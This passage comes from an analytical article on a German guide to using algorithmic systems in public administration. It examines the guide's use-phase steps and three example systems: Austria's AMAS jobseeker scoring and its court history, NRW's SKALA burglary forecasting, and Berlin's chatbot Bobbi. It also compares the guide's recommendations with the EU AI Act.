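The use phase has ten steps. In the first two, technical staff connect the system to the authority's data and software and design what users see. They label the system, mark any handover from software to a human, and provide explanations of the system's limits and each decision. Puntschuh and Fetic note that public employees must be able to understand the results for legal reasons as well.

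The third step is to introduce the system gradually. In a test operation, users can already work with it, but its results don't yet count towards decisions. The authority can then look for discriminatory effects without harming anyone. It could, for example, let caseworkers decide as before and compare their decisions with the software's suggestions. Ideally, caseworkers would decide before seeing the suggestions, because people often don't question a computer's wrong suggestions enough, which Adensamer and colleagues describe as automation bias. Puntschuh and Fetic don't say how long a test should last or what result should stop the launch. An authority would do well to decide both before it sees the results.

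Three steps deal with knowledge. Coordinators organise training for each role and inform affected people about the system. The authority announces the launch and, where possible, publishes the source code. Later, it shares what it has learned with other public bodies.

Monitoring covers both the technology and its effects on people. The authority bases its indicators on the goals it set at the start, puts someone in charge and checks regularly for harm to particular groups. If the harm to society is too great, it has to consider switching the system off or replacing it.

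Complaints can reveal errors that nobody predicted. Puntschuh and Fetic want an office to handle them, an easy way to submit them, human review of problematic cases and a way to reverse wrong decisions. Both employees and citizens should be able to complain, anonymously if they wish. Anonymity protects a caseworker who criticises the employer's software, or a claimant who fears trouble with the office. But the authority can hardly correct an individual decision without knowing whom it affects, so it should also offer a confidential route. Puntschuh and Fetic set no deadlines, although a claimant who can't pay the rent needs a quick reply.

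The guide recommends an external audit because people inside an authority may overlook problems out of habit, institutional constraints or political interest. The authority should publish its documentation, including error rates, and disclose the software, for instance by releasing its source code. It should also give experts technical access to training data or to inputs and outputs, and commission independent audits itself. This goes further than rule 8, which only says that outside bodies should be able to examine a system. However, an authority that buys its software has to plan for the audit before signing the contract, because the supplier can refuse access to the code and data if the contract doesn't cover it.

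In the last step, the authority corrects errors, repairs any damage and adapts the system, for which it needs a permanent budget. In particularly critical cases, it should consider suspending or ending the system's use. Decision-makers take part in this step but not in the monitoring step, where the question of switching the system off first comes up. The team that discovers serious harm might therefore have no authority to stop the system. An authority can prevent this by deciding before the launch who may switch the system off immediately and who must confirm that decision afterwards.

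### What the authority has to decide for itself

The guide's measures are recommendations. Authorities can adopt, change or skip individual steps, and Puntschuh and Fetic set no fixed order. A team in the middle of a project can find its current step, estimate the system's impact if nobody has done so, and choose measures from there. Authorities that already run such software can also use the guide, but they may have missed the best time for some measures, for example if they have signed a contract without a right to audit.

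Puntschuh and Fetic are stricter about systems with a high impact relevance, for which they call all steps and measures "authoritative" (translated). But the authority rates its own systems, and like the developers' guide, this one sets no threshold for a high rating.

The guide acknowledges that its suggestions mean extra work and says this is worthwhile in the long run, but it estimates neither the work nor the savings. Its examples of implementation requirements add up to at least nine workshops, four evaluation reports a year and an external security test. A large employment agency could probably manage that for an important system, but a small town with two people in its IT department would have to choose among the measures, and the guide gives it little help in deciding which are most important to keep.

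## After publication: reception and the fate of the example systems

No evaluation of either guide is known, and no authority or company is known to have described a project that followed one. Teams may still have used them, since a team that works through a checklist internally has little reason to publish that. But without such an account, it is unclear whether the 22 steps prevent mistakes or how many working hours they take.

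Some researchers read the guides, including Adensamer and colleagues, who criticised them in 2022. The nine rules have also circulated on their own. A Vienna website for teachers has a worksheet that requires pupils to read the rules and summarise them briefly, alongside material on "Coded Bias" and how AI discriminates. The worksheet is evidence that the rules have been taken up as teaching material, but not that anyone designs software with them.

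The example systems in the administration guide aren't evidence that it was adopted either. Their operators had trained staff, collected feedback and chosen understandable models before the guide existed, and Puntschuh and Fetic learned from these projects.

### Later tools for public bodies

Several later German-language tools cover similar topics. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, offers public bodies an impact assessment with two checklists. An authority's answers to the first determine which questions it must answer in the second, and the result is a transparency report. The rating therefore has a defined consequence, which the developers' guide lacks.

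A network of labour and social authorities around the German labour ministry went further, with its members committing themselves to follow their AI guidelines. An employee can therefore remind a superior that their authority has promised to follow the guidelines, not just been advised to. A benefit claimant still couldn't enforce that promise in court. Austria's government also has a guide for its own administration, which at least reaches officials with their employer's backing.

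The German network's guidelines also rate potential harm and dependence, but the drafters could have taken this directly from Krafft and Zweig's matrix rather than from the Algo.Rules.

### Three examples without a verdict

Puntschuh and Fetic write in the Bertelsmann Stiftung guide that they don't want to advertise the three example systems or judge their use. They add that the systems don't meet every ethical requirement, and they promise to show both the successes and the setbacks in practice.

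The systems' problems are hard to find in the guide. Short boxes throughout show how the operators handled particular steps, and nearly all the boxes describe something that went well, probably because the sources included interviews with the people responsible for the systems. A reader who skips the case profiles could easily take all three systems for models to copy, including one that a data protection authority had banned four months earlier.

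### AMAS: a ban, three rulings and no system

AMAS was supposed to estimate how likely jobseekers were to find work soon. The Austrian employment service (AMS) commissioned the statistical model from the research firm Synthesis Forschung, and IBM built it into the existing software. According to the guide, it could have affected about 1.2 million people a year.

The model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for turning a person's characteristics into a probability. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, lists ten inputs, including age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments and care duties. Motivation, debts, addiction and housing problems did not count. The score placed each person in one of three groups:

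- Group A had high chances of finding work.
- Group B had medium chances and was to benefit most from support.
- Group C had low chances. Its members could still get 90 to 95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report.

Puntschuh and Fetic present several of the AMS's choices as examples of good practice. The tender required bidders to disclose the method of calculation, and every office named a contact person for the new system. Advisers could correct wrong data during a conversation, and the software then recalculated the score. The AMS also planned a test phase to observe how the advisers' own assessments interacted with the software's.

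The guide's timeline ends with "August 2020: use stopped for now because of criticism" (translated), which considerably understates what happened. On 16 August, the Austrian data protection authority had formally prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021, when it was to become compulsory for advisers, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then.

The authority had two main objections. It found that the law governing the AMS described the service's tasks but did not specifically permit this kind of profiling. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which largely forbids basing decisions with serious effects on a person solely on automated processing. Advisers had the final say, but only under internal guidelines, which the authority considered non-binding and not open to outside review. It could not rule out that some advisers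 would simply adopt the score.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020, the month the guide came out. The judges held that the employment law was a sufficient basis and that the decisions were not automated because advisers made them. They considered whether advisers might follow the score out of routine to be a separate question about how the AMS supervised its staff.

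Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling. It relied on a European Court of Justice judgment from two weeks earlier about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The European court had held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank's decision on a loan depends decisively on the score, even though the bank formally makes the final choice. The Austrian judges applied the same reasoning to AMAS, finding that its score could still be decisive in grouping a jobseeker even if training and instructions showed that it was not the only basis.

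The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the AMS that finding people work was an important enough public interest to justify processing their data, including health data. But it found nothing in the employment law that would permit an automated decision. The outcome therefore depended on how much the score influenced decisions in practice. The lower court had never established this, so it had to hear the case again.

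On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS a second time. PPC Land reports the safeguards on which it relied:

- Advisers always spoke to the jobseeker before settling on an assessment.
- They could, and in some cases had to, depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their correction.
- They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a specialist in their office to check it.
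- The offices recorded corrections, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman, and advisers had to document disagreements.

The court ruled out an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, an EU agency, also writes that the decision supports the "continued use" of AMAS, although there was no system left to use. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, AMS head Johannes Kopf explains that the ban also covered storing the data. The service therefore had to delete everything in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. Kopf does not plan to revive AMAS and thinks that one would probably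 use AI today instead of regression.

### What the dispute means for the guide's advice

The 2025 ruling supports much of the guide's advice. The guide recommends training, explanations, corrections, monitoring and complaint procedures, and these measures helped an authority defend its system in court. Teams now have a legal reason to take them seriously, even if they find them tedious.

However, the ruling is weaker evidence that the measures work. AMAS never became compulsory nationwide, so the judges had to rely largely on the AMS's rules and controls. The data protection authority had warned that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. AMAS never had the few years of normal operation that would have tested this.

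The 2023 ruling also shows that it isn't enough for an authority to state in writing that a human makes the final decision. It needs evidence of what the humans do, such as how often advisers change their own assessment after seeing the score. Puntschuh and Fetic come close to this with the planned AMAS test phase, but their sample tender requirements don't include any such measurement.

The order of the steps is a bigger problem. In the guide, planners check the legal position internally in the fourth planning step, which is mostly about finding political support. The advice to approach the data protection authority comes only in the development phase, in a step on documentation and communication. In the Austrian case, pilot use began at the end of 2018 and the authority opened its review in March 2020. If the AMS had settled the legal basis with the authority before ordering the software,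 it might have avoided the ban or at least spent less on a system it had to delete. For a system with such serious effects, consultation with the authority belongs at the very beginning.

The courts also did not decide the most political questions, which were whether people with medium chances should get the most help and whether sex and care duties should influence access to training. Under the guide, planners should write down such goals and conflicts, but the authority and, ultimately, elected politicians still make the choice.

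### SKALA: forecasts for patrols

SKALA forecasts where home and business burglaries and vehicle crime are likely, but makes no forecasts about individuals. The criminal police office of North Rhine-Westphalia (LKA NRW) developed it in-house from police statistics and data on infrastructure and population. The developers compared several models and chose a decision tree, which splits cases by a series of simple questions, because officers could understand it more easily than a neural network. According to the guide, 26 district police authorities used SKALA in 2020.

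LKA NRW's final project report, *Abschlussbericht SKALA* (2019), presents the results cautiously. Its best figure for residential areas is a risk up to four times that of other areas in the same police district. The influence of individual variables changed with the season and the district, and forecast quality depended heavily on good, timely data. A model that works well in one city may therefore need different weights in another.

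Finding risky areas does not necessarily prevent burglaries, because a patrol may deter a burglar, move the burglary to another street or make no difference. LKA NRW's own evaluation office and GISS, a social research institute in Bremen, jointly evaluated the project more broadly in *Kooperative Evaluation des Projektes SKALA* (2018). This is better than a purely internal review, but less independent than the external audits that Puntschuh and Fetic recommend.

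The guide's profile of SKALA leaves out possible harm to residents, which is where the guide's own method matters most. Under "impact relevance", it gives the number of police authorities and the hoped-for benefits to planning. Elsewhere, Puntschuh and Fetic ask what predictive policing might do to a neighbourhood in the long run, and they could have tried to answer that here. For example, more patrols might lead to more stops and more recorded offences in an area, even if the model uses no personal data.

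It is unclear whether the police still use SKALA in 2026. *Aktueller Stand beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der nordrhein-westfälischen Polizei* (Ministerium des Innern NRW, 2025), the interior ministry's report to the state parliament on police AI, does not mention it. The report covers tools for searching seized images, sorting case files, transcribing and translating, and a new AI infrastructure that cost about €20 million. But the guide classes SKALA as a rule-based system that doesn't learn, so the ministry may not have counted it as AI.

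### Bobbi: Berlin's chatbot

Bobbi went online in 2017 to answer questions about Berlin's public services, such as which documents residents need and which office is responsible. The city's IT service centre, which also runs the public telephone line 115, developed it with the Technical University of Berlin. By 2020, it worked in nine languages. About 3,000 people a month used it before the pandemic, then enquiries rose to over 10,000 a month. Because the first figure is for people and the second is for enquiries, they don't show that the number of users tripled.

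The project started with few fixed requirements, and the team revised them as it went along. The team did set some limits in advance, including using only technology it could fully control and operating only within the EU's area of legal protection. Users could rate an answer with a thumb up or down, and the team used the poor ratings to find conversations that needed work.

Such ratings are useful and easy to collect, but they mostly catch answers that users recognise as bad. Someone who wrongly learns that a benefit is unavailable may thank the chatbot and never apply. The guide's profile plays down this risk by describing Bobbi as a service that "merely" provides information (translated). The risk would grow if Bobbi helped people fill in applications, which the city was considering in 2020. It is unclear whether this happened or what form the chatbot takes today.

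### What the EU AI Act now requires

Some of the guides' recommendations now have counterparts in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Labelling, human control and impact assessment were common demands long before, so the overlap doesn't show that the guides influenced the law. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants or deciding on public benefits.

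An EU amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| Recommendation | Counterpart in the AI Act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Label the system | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
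| Keep humans in control | Trained people must be able to override or stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| Estimate the impact | Public bodies must assess the effects of most listed high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain decisions | People can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them | Tied to the high-risk category, so probably little effect before December 2027 |

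The Act covers AI systems but not software that merely carries out rules written by people, while the Algo.Rules cover both. Statewatch's *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit*, a report on predictive policing, notes that most of the systems it discusses use classical statistical methods. Lawyers could argue about whether a regression model like AMAS counts as AI. The strictest rules would probably not apply to SKALA in any case, because the Act's provisions on predicting crime concern individuals rather than places. According to the Ministerium des Innern NRW, the police in North Rhine-Westphalia are nevertheless preparing for the Act by appointing a person to supervise AI and setting up a governance structure.

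Many of the guide's other suggestions remain voluntary under the Act. An authority doesn't have to publish its source code, commission an independent audit of its system's social effects, run a trial in which the results don't yet count, or give jobseekers or claimants a say in the design. People can complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, but the Act doesn't require the office using the software to set up the easy, anonymous complaint channel that Puntschuh and Fetic describe. For systems outside the high-risk category, almost everything in the guide is still voluntary unless data protection or administrative law requires it.
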